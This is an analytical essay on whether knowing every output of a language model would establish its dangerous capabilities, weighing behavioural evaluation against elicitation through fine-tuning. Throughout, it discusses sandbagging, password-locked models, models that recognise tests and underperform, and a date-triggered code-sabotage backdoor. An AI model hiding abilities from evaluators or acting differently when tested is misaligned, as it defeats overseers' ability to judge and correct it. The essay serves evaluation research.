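# Does predicting all of an AI model's outputs establish its dangerous capabilities?

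## The question and the ideas it needs

Companies that build large AI models test new ones for dangerous capabilities, and so do government institutes. A dangerous capability is something a model can do, alone or when a person uses it, that could cause severe harm, such as giving real help with a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Testers give the model tasks, read its outputs, and infer what it can do from a limited number of results.

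If someone could predict a model's output for every possible input, would that establish whether the model has a dangerous capability, or would someone still have to test its abilities?

Nobody has complete knowledge of any large model's outputs, but the question is still worth asking because present tests might miss dangerous capabilities for two different reasons. Testers may have seen too little of the model's behaviour, a problem that complete knowledge of its outputs would solve. Or some abilities may leave no trace in the outputs of the model in its current form, so even complete knowledge of those outputs would not reveal them.

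### What a language model computes

A language model does not work on text directly. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the core of the model as a function: a finite list of tokens goes in, and one number, a score, comes out for every token in the vocabulary. A further step turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The usual formula, called softmax, gives a token with score z_i the probability

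p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T, the temperature, is a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 they are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so a lower temperature favours the leading token more strongly.

The software then picks a token, either at random according to these probabilities or by always taking the most likely one. It adds the token to the list and runs the function again. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 runs, and the probability of that exact reply is the product of 300 probabilities.

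A model's output function gives the model's output, or the probabilities of its possible outputs, for each possible input while the weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) stay fixed. Exhaustive output prediction means knowing this entire function correctly, however that knowledge was obtained. When the model chooses tokens by random draw, it is enough to know the correct probabilities without knowing which token will be drawn.

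Many of the worrying cases involve agents. A model works as an agent when the software around it, called a scaffold, gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts. Suppose an agent has to find a weakness in a practice server. The model outputs a command, the scaffold runs it, and the server's response is added to the model's input. The next command therefore depends on the instructions and all earlier commands and responses. An agent's output function has an entry for every possible history of this kind, including ones no real server would produce. It specifies the model's next command after each history but not how the server will respond, much as a complete chess repertoire specifies one player's reply to every position but not which game will be played.

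### What the tests measure

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) distinguish dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model is able to cause extreme harm, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it has a propensity to use its abilities that way. Later work has kept this distinction. They list nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation (a model breaking out of its environment and running copies of itself elsewhere). Each involves several skills. Cyber-offence, for instance, includes finding vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, making good decisions once inside a network, and evading detection.

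An evaluation needs tasks and a rule for what counts as success, and a poor choice of either can spoil it. Harding and Sharadin give the example of testing whether a man named Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If the examiner uses Yuan vases instead, Kevin's score is evidence of his skill with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. Testers of dangerous capabilities often have to use substitutes too. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an introduction from a Washington policy institute, points out that a safe test cannot perfectly reproduce a classified network, an advanced laboratory or a real crisis.

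According to the same introduction, an impressive skill becomes dangerous only when it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm, and the obstacles differ between a novice, an expert and a state. This explains the interest in uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with the model than without it. CSIS reports two biology studies with different results. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts with only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to AI made no significant difference to completing a multi-stage task. These results do not contradict each other, because the first study measured writing and the second measured laboratory work. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

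What a model can do differs from what it tends to do, just as a locksmith can burgle houses but usually does not. A refusal from a model that can answer a question can look exactly like a refusal from one that cannot. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), a survey of open problems, notes that a low benchmark score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that it misunderstood what the tester wanted, or that safety training has suppressed an ability it still has. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a system with excellent communication skills will do worse at persuasion tasks if it has little inclination to manipulate people. General capability is also a poor proxy for inclination, since *PropensityBench* (2025) reports only a weak link between how capable models are in general and how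 readily they act unsafely.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. Tests measure performance, and an output function describes it completely. The disagreement begins over whether the function therefore describes competence completely as well.

Evidence can come from a model's behaviour or its internals. A behavioural, or black-box, evaluation uses only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box evidence comes from the model's weights or its internal activity as it runs. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) combines this distinction with the one between capability and propensity in a four-cell grid, since a tester can assess either capability or propensity through either behaviour or internals. Predicting every output would provide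 all the behavioural evidence for both, but no white-box evidence.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

Anwar and colleagues distinguish three claims that someone might make about a capability: that it is completely absent from a model, that it is partially present, or that it is robustly present. One way they suggest of making such claims exact is to name a set of inputs. Let f be the model, g the function that performs the task correctly, and A a set of relevant inputs. Then the model has capability g over A if

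f(x) ≈ g(x) for every x in A.

A model that adds two-digit numbers correctly but fails on longer ones has the capability over a small A, which makes it a case of partial presence. Real cases have stranger limits. The survey cites a finding that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, counted much less accurately when the right answer was an uncommon number such as 83 than when it was a common one such as 100, a limit no one would predict from knowing how people count.

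The three claims call for different amounts of evidence. A few good answers show that a capability is at least partly present, if luck and copying can be excluded. To show that it is robustly present, a tester has to cover all of A. Showing that it is absent takes the most evidence, because the tester has to exclude every phrasing, language, tool and method that might bring a success, and nobody has a list of those. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement of research priorities from an international meeting, mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to users who asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release. Shevlane and colleagues report that many months after GPT-3 came out, researchers found that it did significantly better on some tasks if the prompt led it to write out its reasoning. The model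 already had this ability, and everyone who had tested it had underrated it. *The Singapore Consensus* concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

Two imaginary models show how deep the difficulty goes. Suppose an examiner has 500 questions on virology.

The first model is a look-up table that contains only those 500 questions and an expert's answer to each. It scores 100 per cent but returns nothing for any other question. The score is accurate, but an examiner who concludes from it that the model could help someone work with pathogens is wrong.

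The second model contains real expertise and also a small sub-model that lacks it. The model checks whether each question is one of the 500. The sub-model answers those questions badly, and the model uses its expertise to answer any others. It therefore scores close to zero and the examiner reports that the capability is absent, but a member of the public who asks a different question gets an expert answer.

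Neither model is realistic, and realism is beside the point. For any finite set of test inputs, and any results on them, some rule gives exactly those results on the test and anything one likes everywhere else. A longer test does not help, because the table can grow with it and so can the second model's list. Any conclusion about untested inputs therefore rests on an assumption about how the model carries on beyond the tested ones. The assumption may be a very good one. It is still an assumption, and two people who disagree about it can look at the same score sheet and come away with opposite opinions. (Drawing the test questions at random supports a statistical conclusion, within limits.)

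The second model resembles some real systems. Volkswagen sold cars whose software detected an emissions test and cut emissions for the duration of the test. A reader of *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, a June 2023 forum post, cited that scandal in objecting to the post's proposal, arguing that a developer could train a model to be "really dumb" unless the prompt began with a secret string. Researchers have since built such password-locked models to study them. Shevlane and colleagues recommend that testers keep some evaluations private, which is a good defence against the look-up table but a poorer one against a model that recognises tests by their general style, an ability called evaluation awareness.

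Predicting every output would expose both imaginary models, because it covers the questions outside the test. The predictions would include the table's blanks and the expert replies that the second model gives to everyone except the examiner. This is the main reason for wanting predictions over all inputs, but there is also a practical one. Chan observes in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* that a model in public use meets a far wider range of conditions than any laboratory can test. He hopes that a scientific understanding of how models generalise could supply the missing results without anyone running the tests.

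Actual proposals involve predicting only some of a model's outputs. In a prediction-based evaluation, a judge assesses how well someone understands a model by how well they predict its behaviour on tests not yet run. The forum post of June 2023 proposed that developers predict next-token probabilities on prompts supplied by a government, without running the model and within a fixed margin of error. Its author first called this a sufficient condition for deploying a powerful model, but withdrew that claim within the month. A few hundred prompts are also a finite test, so success on them is evidence about the output function as a whole, but far less than full knowledge of it.

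### Elicitation, sandbagging and the system boundary

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, scaffolding or fine-tuning (further training that changes the weights of an already trained model). Prompting can help a model in the way that translating a mathematics exam helps a pupil who reads the original language badly. She may then pass, although the translation taught her no mathematics. Fine-tuning is more like giving her a month of lessons before she retakes the exam. If she then passes, it is not obvious how much of that ability she already had. Anwar and colleagues regard prompting and fine-tuning as good ways to reveal a capability, but not as rigorous ways to show that a model lacks one.

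A model is sandbagging when it performs below its ability on a test, either as its own strategy or because someone trained it to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists among the most urgent research needs evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

The system boundary is the choice of what to assess: the bare weights, the model with its tools, or anything that people can make from the weights. What the system can do depends on this choice. Harding and Sharadin count only the core function from tokens to scores as the model, and treat even the tokenizer as one of the background conditions of a test. Shevlane and colleagues want testers to study models both with and without external tools, other models and output filters. The choice matters here because each boundary has its own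 output function. A filter that blocks certain replies changes the product's outputs but not the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the resulting model has a new output function, and knowledge of the old one does not automatically carry over.

### Three answers

One answer is that predicting all of a model's outputs is enough to establish its dangerous capabilities, because a model does everything it can do by giving some output to some input, and the prediction covers every input and its output.

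Another answer is that a model's capabilities are what people can get it to do with training and tools, so the current model's outputs show only part of them. The philosophical starting point for this answer is Harding and Sharadin's definition, on which a model can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

The last is that a verdict needs evidence from inside the model, because we have to know why the model behaves as it does, as well as how it behaves. Evan Hubinger argued for such evaluations in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), though mainly to check a model's alignment. He expected behavioural tests to work fairly well for capabilities, because he thought it would be hard for a model to hide an ability while being fine-tuned to show it.

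## The case that complete prediction is enough

A language model affects the world only through its outputs. It would help someone grow a virus by producing text that the person reads, or break into a server by producing commands that a scaffold runs. Someone who knows the model's output for every input therefore knows everything it can do with its present weights.

Information about a model's situation also reaches it only through its input. Suppose a developer trained a model to write sound code until 2030 and sabotaged code afterwards. The model has no clock and keeps nothing between runs except what the scaffold puts back into its input. It can detect that 2030 has come only if its input tokens include the date or some clue to it. The output function has one entry for a coding task dated 2029 and another for the same task dated 2030, and anyone who knew the whole function would see that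 they differ.

A complete prediction also covers the other tricks that spoil ordinary tests. Passwords and rare triggers are inputs, so the prediction includes the model's responses to them. A model that recognises tests has to do so from the wording, the tools on offer, or files that look too tidy to be real, and the prediction also covers the same tasks without those signs. Someone with a complete prediction therefore doesn't have to guess which inputs matter, as a tester does.

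This claim covers a fixed model only, and not abilities that a model gains or regains only through retraining.

### Turner's proposal

In the June 2023 forum post *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, proposed a related test. A company would have to predict its model's next-token probabilities on a few hundred varied prompts, with new prompts for each attempt. For example, given the unfinished sentence "In the year 2042, humans finally", the company would have to say which tokens were most likely to come next and how likely each was.

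Turner wanted to measure the errors in log-probabilities. Suppose the company gives "unlocked" a probability of 0.04 and the model gives it 0.05. In a simple version of this score, the error is ln(0.05/0.04), or about 0.22. Predicting 0.4 when the model gives 0.5 gives the same error, because the score depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. The average error across all prompts would have to stay below a fixed limit, and the government could give more weight to important prompts, such as attempts to turn the model into an agent. The company could use other AI systems to help, but only systems whose outputs it could itself predict to the same standard.

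Turner thought that developers would have to understand a model very well to predict it in such detail, and that developers who understood it would be less likely to release something dangerous by accident. He did not expect anyone to identify dangers from the predicted probabilities themselves. The test would not depend on anyone's theory of which evaluations reveal which abilities. A company that said it had only slightly fine-tuned an approved model would still have to predict the new one. The test would also give companies a commercial reason to study how their models work.

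He acknowledged that the test might be too strict, since meeting it for even a two-layer model with 6.3 million parameters would probably take serious effort. He suggested starting with a generous error limit and tightening it later. He also thought it possible, though unlikely, that developers would understand the important parts of a model and still not realise that it becomes dangerous when it generates long stretches of text, with each token feeding into the next.

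Turner admitted that the secret string that switches on a model's abilities worried him, and readers suggested other ways to cheat the test. One proposed training the model to rely on simple statistics about which word follows which, then using those statistics to predict it. Turner replied that this would badly damage the model's performance. Another reader pointed out that developers could make a model predictable on the kinds of input they expected in the test and leave it unpredictable elsewhere. Hubinger doubted that success at predicting testable cases would carry over to the dangerous ones, and after that exchange Turner stopped calling the test sufficient. In March 2024 he withdrew his endorsement of the whole proposal because he no longer believed in deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might hide its real aims during training, and not because he had found a new fault in the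 test.

The trick with word statistics works only because the test allows some error. The other ways to cheat rely on the test using a few hundred prompts instead of all possible prompts. Complete prediction allows no error and covers every prompt, so it would include the replies that follow the secret string and the otherwise unpredictable behaviour on unexpected inputs.

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetical steps, and another reader claimed to be able to predict each step separately by memorising the weights. Someone who chained the steps together would predict the model perfectly but might understand nothing about it. That would defeat Turner's test, because he wanted prediction to be a sign of understanding. (He answered elsewhere in the thread that developers should have to predict combined systems as well as their parts.) It does not weaken the view that complete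 prediction is enough, because on that view the outputs themselves are the evidence, however anyone came to know them.

A reader pointed out that, taken literally, Turner's rule would let a company deploy a model that it reliably predicted would cause harm. Turner agreed that his test was meant to show that a model was predictable, and that other checks would have to show that it was safe. Even with a list of every output, someone would still need a rule for deciding which outputs are dangerous.

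Chan includes such a rule in his version of the idea. Developers predict whether the model will succeed or fail at each of a set of unseen tasks, in a monitored setting where they cannot run those tasks on the model. A developer who is right about half the time has done no better than chance. Each prediction contains far less information than a set of token probabilities, but it is already a claim about what the model can do.

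### Reading a capability off the outputs

The view needs a definition of capability that connects outputs to abilities. Harding and Sharadin describe one that they call the orthodox analysis, after a standard account in philosophy of what "can" means, and they think most people who work on machine learning assume something like it. It says that a model can do a task if and only if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds across the questions that make up the task. Harding and Sharadin find this definition inadequate, for a reason given below.

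Background conditions are everything about the test apart from the model and the question. The most important is the prompting strategy, which turns a question into an input. To test addition, one strategy might turn the pair (23, 34) into "What is 23 + 34?", and another might add an instruction to show the working. The conditions also include the method of choosing tokens from the model's probabilities.

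To apply the definition, an evaluator has to choose the questions and a rule for success. Let w(q) be the weight given to question q, with all the weights adding up to 1. Let B(q) be the input that conditions B produce from that question, and let P(y | x) be the probability that the model gives output y to input x. Finally, let S(q, y) be 1 if y is a successful answer to q, and 0 if it is not. The success rate under conditions B is then

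R(B) = Σ_q w(q) Σ_y P(y | B(q)) S(q, y)

and the model has the capability if R(B) ≥ r for at least one permitted B, where r is the rate that counts as reliable.

The output function supplies P, and the evaluator chooses everything else. So anyone who knows the output function and has made these choices can work out whether the model has the capability without running any tests. A toy case has two questions of equal weight and r set at 0.9.

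| Prompting strategy | Chance of success, question 1 | Chance of success, question 2 | R(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask plainly | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Ask for the working | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Put the password first | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

This model has the capability, because one strategy makes it score above 0.9. A tester who doesn't know about the password measures 0.70 at most and reports that the model lacks the capability.

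Predicting the effect of a change in how the software picks tokens also requires no extra knowledge. For example, given the token probabilities at temperature 1, anyone can calculate those at temperature 0.5 by squaring each one and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

Agents are a harder case for this view because their success also depends on how the world responds. The probability of a particular attack on a server is the product of the model's probabilities for each command and the server's probabilities for each response. The output function gives only the model's probabilities. A defender of the view can fairly reply that the server's probabilities are facts about the server. An engineer could measure them by running the predicted commands on a copy of the server, with the model switched off.

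A person who uses the model plays the same part as the server. Harding and Sharadin point out that inexperienced programmers may be able to write malware with a model's help even if the model can't write malware itself. Complete prediction tells an evaluator how the model would reply to these programmers, but judging whether they could succeed also requires knowing what they would ask, what they would do with the replies, and what they would ask next.

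### A model that outputs random tokens

Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token from its whole vocabulary with equal probability. It might write any text that a real model might write. If being able to do something only meant having some chance of doing it, UNIFORM could design a virus, prove a theorem and do everything else that anyone can do in writing.

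The orthodox analysis avoids this by requiring reliability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, UNIFORM's chance of producing a particular 300-token answer is 1 in 50,000^300, or about 1 in 10^1410. Allowing for a billion billion acceptable wordings makes no practical difference.

It is harder to say how reliable a model must be before its ability is dangerous. Harding and Sharadin observe that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, it may be enough to cause concern that the model does it in a single situation. The answer also depends on whether the user can recognise a success. Suppose a model writes a working attack on a program once in every 100 attempts. Someone who can test each attempt has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that works in 500 tries. A model that gives a correct laboratory protocol once in 100 attempts is much less useful to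 a novice, who cannot tell the correct protocol from the 99 wrong ones.

So r should be low for some dangers and high for others. Complete prediction works with any threshold because it gives the exact success rate. Ordinary tests, by contrast, can miss rare successes. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, a tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes, the same result as for a model that never succeeds.

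### Right answers by coincidence

Harding and Sharadin reject the orthodox analysis because a model can give right answers without doing the task. In their example, a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57, which is correct, but it has only followed an instruction to repeat a number. In a variant, the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60 whatever the question is, and the model happens to pick 57.

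An evaluator can easily deal with both cases by looking at the whole task. Of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, 38 add up to 57, so a model that always outputs 57 is right less than 0.5% of the time. A model that picks at random from the whole numbers between 50 and 60 does about as badly.

In practice, a model can give right answers by coincidence throughout an entire test. Harding and Sharadin report the case of BERT, a language model from 2018 that did well on standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that much of its success came from simple shortcuts, such as treating one sentence as following from another whenever the two shared enough words. When the researchers wrote examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance dropped. In another case, GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of questions about cause and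 effect.

To catch such cases, Harding and Sharadin propose changing the input and checking the output. If a model is really adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and stay the same when "What is 23 + 34?" becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model told to output 57 fails the first check, and the model told to pick a random number fails the second, since its answer will probably change even though the question means the same thing.

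Complete prediction already includes the result of every such check. To show that a success was a coincidence, researchers look for an input where the shortcut and the real ability give different answers. If such an input exists, complete prediction covers it. The 57 example, though a serious problem for anyone with a limited set of test results, is therefore not much of a problem for someone who knows all the outputs.

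A shortcut might give the right answer on every input. Harding and Sharadin accept that this would count as an ability. They think it would be fair to say that Kevin, their imaginary judge of Ming vases, could detect forgeries if he had memorised every Ming vase there is, or used a rule of thumb that was right about all vases.

Harding and Sharadin do hold that some differences could never show up in behaviour. Real understanding of language might be one, if a system that only tracked which words occur together could produce the same outputs in all conditions as a system that understood them. They suggest that researchers may have to look inside a model to settle such questions. The difference matters to a philosopher of language, but it is hard to see why it should matter to someone worried about harm from a fixed model, because the two systems would give the same help to the same people.

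### Inputs that contain the answer

The orthodox analysis has another weakness, which requires changing the definition. Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function from questions to inputs. One such function turns each question into the instruction "Copy out the following text", followed by the correct answer. Any model that can copy text would then succeed at every task with a written answer, and would count as able to design a biological weapon even if all it could do was copy.

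The output function correctly records that the model repeats a weapon design when given one and told to repeat it. Counting that entry as a success is a mistake, and complete prediction does not help prevent it.

The natural remedy is to permit only inputs that a user could write without knowing the answer. This fits how Harding and Sharadin would test a model for a particular use. For a model that a company offers through a website, they would normally vary only the prompting strategy, because users control nothing else. Some customer-service products also restrict users to a fixed menu of questions. Limiting inputs by what users know is a further restriction of the same kind.

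The limit should apply to inputs that contain the answer, not to every input a user doesn't know, such as a password. Most users could not guess a password of twelve random letters, but it contains less than 60 bits of information, which is far too little to hold ten pages of laboratory instructions. If the model produces those ten pages after receiving the password, the instructions came from the model. The password should therefore count as a permitted input, particularly since the developer knows it and it may leak.

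Hints are less clear-cut. Suppose an expert writes out nine steps of a ten-step procedure and the model supplies the tenth. A novice could not have written that input, so it doesn't show what the model does for novices. But the model's answer may be the help that an expert stuck on the tenth step needed. The verdict therefore has to be specific to a kind of user, and the permitted inputs will differ for each kind.

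An answer can also come from the user's choices among outputs. Someone could run UNIFORM one token at a time and keep only the correct tokens. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, each correct token takes 50,000 draws on average, so a 300-token answer takes about 15 million, which a computer could easily do. But the user has to know the answer in order to choose, so UNIFORM has contributed nothing. By contrast, the attacker who runs 500 attempts can see which one works without knowing how to produce it.

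With this limit in place, the definition no longer classes photocopiers as dangerous. However, the output function alone is no longer enough to establish whether a model has dangerous capabilities, because the answer also depends on what a novice can write and which wrong answers an expert would spot. Finding that out requires studying people, but complete prediction still makes further testing of the model unnecessary.

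### Block's table

In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block made an argument that seems to threaten any attempt to judge a machine by its outputs. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour, all written in advance by its programmers. When a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass for an intelligent person for the whole hour. Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster, because all the intelligence it showed was its programmers'. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it.

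Nobody could build such a machine, because there are far too many possible conversations, but Block's argument requires only that it be possible in principle. If he is right, two systems can give the same output for every input even though only one of them is intelligent, so knowing every output would not settle whether a machine thinks.

Murty, Paradise and Sharma argue in *Pseudointelligence* (2023) that calling a model intelligent is meaningful only relative to a particular evaluator. They borrow the idea from pseudorandomness, where a simple rule can generate numbers that look random to any tester with limited computing power. Similarly, a table might look intelligent to an examiner who can ask it only a limited number of questions. Someone with a complete output function has no such limit, and would see that Block's machine has nothing to print after the hour ends. That person still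 could not tell how the machine produced its replies during the hour, which is what Block cared about.

Whether a system is dangerous is a separate question from whether it is intelligent. Suppose the conversations stored in Block's table include correct, patient advice on growing a pathogen, with an answer to every problem a novice might run into. The novice would receive the same text from the table as from a machine that understands biology, so the uplift and the danger would be the same. A library can also be dangerous in this way without understanding its books. Block's argument gives a good reason not to infer intelligence from outputs, but no reason to think that a fixed system could be more or less dangerous than its outputs make it.

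The process does matter to an evaluator who has seen only some of the outputs. Such an evaluator should expect good answers to new questions if the model has a general method, but not if it works like a table and the questions fall outside it. An evaluator who can predict every output doesn't have to guess about unseen ones.

How a system produces its outputs would also matter if someone changed the system. Suppose a table of answers about one family of viruses gives exactly the same outputs as a model with real expertise, including the same refusals and blanks. The two are equally dangerous as they stand. But a week of further training on a related family might turn the model into a capable assistant, while someone would have to write every new answer into the table by hand. Their current outputs don't show which system is the model, because those outputs are identical.

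## The case that capability is what can be drawn out of a model

In ordinary speech, people keep an ability while they are not using it. A surgeon on holiday can still operate, in the sense that she would do so successfully if she tried. On the view that capability is what can be drawn out of a model, a model is likewise capable of whatever it would do if it tried, or if someone worked on it. Its outputs with its present weights are therefore only part of the evidence.

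This view is an objection to complete prediction only if a model can have an ability that no input brings out. An ability that appears only with a password or an unusual prompt is not enough, because complete prediction covers those inputs.

### Competence and performance

The distinction between having an ability (competence) and showing it (performance) comes from cognitive science. Harding and Sharadin illustrate it with Kevin, their judge of Ming vases. Kevin will get some vases wrong in bad light or when he is distracted, but he hasn't lost his skill. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who understands that other people can have false beliefs, but fails a test of this because the wording of the question confuses her.

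A language model's performance also varies a great deal while its weights stay the same. Harding and Sharadin mention causes such as worked examples in the prompt, instructions to reason in writing, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. On one set of abstract puzzles, researchers raised a model's scores considerably just by changing how the text was split into tokens. Harding and Sharadin think that in all these cases the ability stays the same and only the method of eliciting it changes.

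*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a paper on whether language models have minds, lists three reasons a model might perform below its competence. The test may make extra demands unrelated to the ability being tested, the model may run into limits on how much it can compute, or another process inside it may interfere.

Complete prediction can deal with failures caused by extra task demands, and often with those caused by limits on computation. If a model fails because of a question's wording, the prediction also covers its answers to better wordings. If it fails because it needs more steps, the prediction covers inputs that tell it to reason at length. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions, may fail a false-belief test because of the format but still show competence in the probabilities it gives to alternative answers.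 The prediction covers those probabilities too, because they are part of the output function.

Interference is a harder case. If it occurs only with some inputs, the ability still appears in the predicted outputs for the others. But an internal process could, in principle, suppress the right answer for every input. The ability would then appear in the outputs only if someone changed the weights.

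### What a model would do if it tried

Philosophers have long defined abilities by what people would do under some condition. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) recounts the history. In 1912 G. E. Moore proposed that a person can do anything they would do if they chose to. Later philosophers mostly replaced choosing with trying, partly because people do some things without first choosing to.

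Harding and Sharadin adapt this idea to machine learning as the conditional analysis of model abilities. On their definition, a model can do a task if and only if there are some background conditions in which, across the task's questions, its output reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task. Unlike the orthodox analysis, which is based on how often the model succeeds, theirs is based on how often it succeeds when it tries.

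To apply the definition, an evaluator first chooses the questions, a rule for success and the background conditions, as in the orthodox analysis. The background conditions include filters and any instructions that a company inserts before the user's message. Harding and Sharadin accept that the boundary between the model and its background conditions is largely a convention. They suggest treating a feature as part of the model to the extent that evaluators keep it the same in every test, and they would regard a sufficiently complex scaffold as creating a new model.

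The evaluator then has to decide which outputs are attempts. An output is an attempt at addition if adding explains it better than anything else the model might be doing, such as guessing, refusing or repeating a number. The model doesn't need a will or desires to try in this sense. Harding and Sharadin propose the check they also use to expose coincidences, which is whether the output changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does. An attempt doesn't have to succeed. A model that adds each column of digits but never carries will get many sums wrong, but it is still trying to add because it passes the check.

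Finally, the evaluator discards everything that isn't an attempt and works out the success rate among the rest. In the notation used for the orthodox analysis, where B stands for the background conditions, let t(q, y) be 1 if output y is an attempt at question q, and 0 if it is not. The success rate among attempts is

R_try(B) = [Σ_q w(q) Σ_y P(y | B(q)) t(q, y) S(q, y)] / [Σ_q w(q) Σ_y P(y | B(q)) t(q, y)]

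Suppose a model receives 100 sums, refuses 40, and gets 57 of the other 60 right. Its success rate is 57% overall but 95% on the sums it attempts.

Harding and Sharadin think that safety training mostly affects how often a model attempts harmful tasks, not how well it does them when it tries. Putting worked examples in a prompt also affects how often it attempts a task, while asking for written reasoning makes its attempts more likely to succeed. They warn against drawing conclusions about a model that attempts only a narrow range of questions, since there are few outputs to judge it by.

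The definition also deals with prompts that contain the answer. A model that copies the answer from its prompt is trying to copy, not to solve the problem. An evaluator can confirm this by putting a wrong answer in the prompt and seeing whether the model repeats it.

So far, none of this goes beyond complete prediction. The check for attempts uses only the model's outputs for altered inputs, so anyone who knew the output function could work out R_try for any background conditions without running the model. (Harding and Sharadin do think that some explanations of a model's outputs can be confirmed only by looking inside it.)

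### A model that never tries

Harding and Sharadin raise a harder case. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt, however hostile, ever made a model try to write hate speech. The denominator of R_try would then be zero, leaving R_try undefined. (Softmax gives every token some probability, so in a real model the denominator would be tiny instead of zero, but a success rate based on such rare outputs would mean little.) It seems natural to say that the training has removed the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would write hate speech if it tried. Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether there is a definite answer to what it would do.

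In 1968, the philosopher Keith Lehrer raised the same problem about people. In Kittle's version, someone offers Larry a bowl of red sweets. Larry has a pathological aversion to red sweets and cannot even try to take one. If he did try, he would succeed, because his arm works and the bowl is within reach. The definition therefore implies that he can take a sweet, but it seems clear that he can't.

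Harding and Sharadin mention that other philosophers have proposed handling such cases by requiring that the person have some suitable action practically available. For a model that only writes text, Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. A model that never tries to write hate speech would then lack the ability to write it.

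Kittle argues that this kind of repair fails for people. Under the repair, an action counts as available if the person could reasonably decide on it. But if Larry doesn't know about his phobia, he could decide to take a sweet and still be unable to try. Kittle also objects more generally that trying to do something is just acting, described in a way that leaves open whether the action succeeds. Asking whether Larry can try is therefore asking what he is able to do, which the definition was supposed to explain. The definition will still fail in cases like Larry's unless the extra condition correctly specifies what he is able to do. But a condition that does this is already a full account of ability, so the words "if he tried" add nothing.

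A similar dilemma arises for models. If availability is just the probability of certain outputs, predicting all of a model's outputs establishes it, and the two views agree. To distinguish the views, we have to explain what a model that never tries a task would do if it tried. No input can show this, because the model doesn't try on any input, so we have to change the model to find out.

Harding and Sharadin partly agree with this view. They count a fine-tuned model as a different model, because they see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from its weights. But they say that if a model needs very little computing to learn a task, compared with its original training, this is indirect evidence that it already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of computing needed could measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

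In the strongest form of this view, anything that a small amount of training can make a model do counts as a capability, even if the model couldn't do it before.

### Three models that cannot add

Suppose three models give the wrong answer, "0", whenever they are asked to add two three-digit numbers, except that Model A adds correctly if its prompt contains a password. Models B and C have no such password, and they give the same outputs as each other for every possible input, including inputs unrelated to arithmetic. But Model B adds well after fine-tuning on 20 examples, while Model C needs thousands.

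| Invented model | Correct without password | Correct with password | Correct after 20 training examples | Correct after 5,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Model B | 0% | 0% | 97% | 99% |
| Model C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97% |

Complete prediction distinguishes Model A from the others, because it covers the prompts that contain the password. It can't distinguish Model B from Model C, because they have the same output function. The orthodox analysis implies that neither Model B nor Model C can add.

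There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so 20 examples cover about one pair in 40,000. Model B can't have memorised the rest. The examples also don't prove that the rule is addition, because many other rules fit 20 sums equally well. If Model B adds correctly after so few examples, its weights must already have been very close to weights that can add.

Being close to an ability is still different from having it, so Model B might learn quickly rather than have a hidden skill.

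Whether fine-tuning revealed a skill or created it matters less to someone worried about danger. Suppose the skill is planning an attack on a computer network instead of adding. Anyone who can fine-tune Model B gets a capable assistant after 20 examples either way. Those who think complete prediction is enough say it doesn't matter whether a model truly understands biology, as long as it gives the same help. By the same reasoning, it doesn't matter here whether Model B truly had the skill before training.

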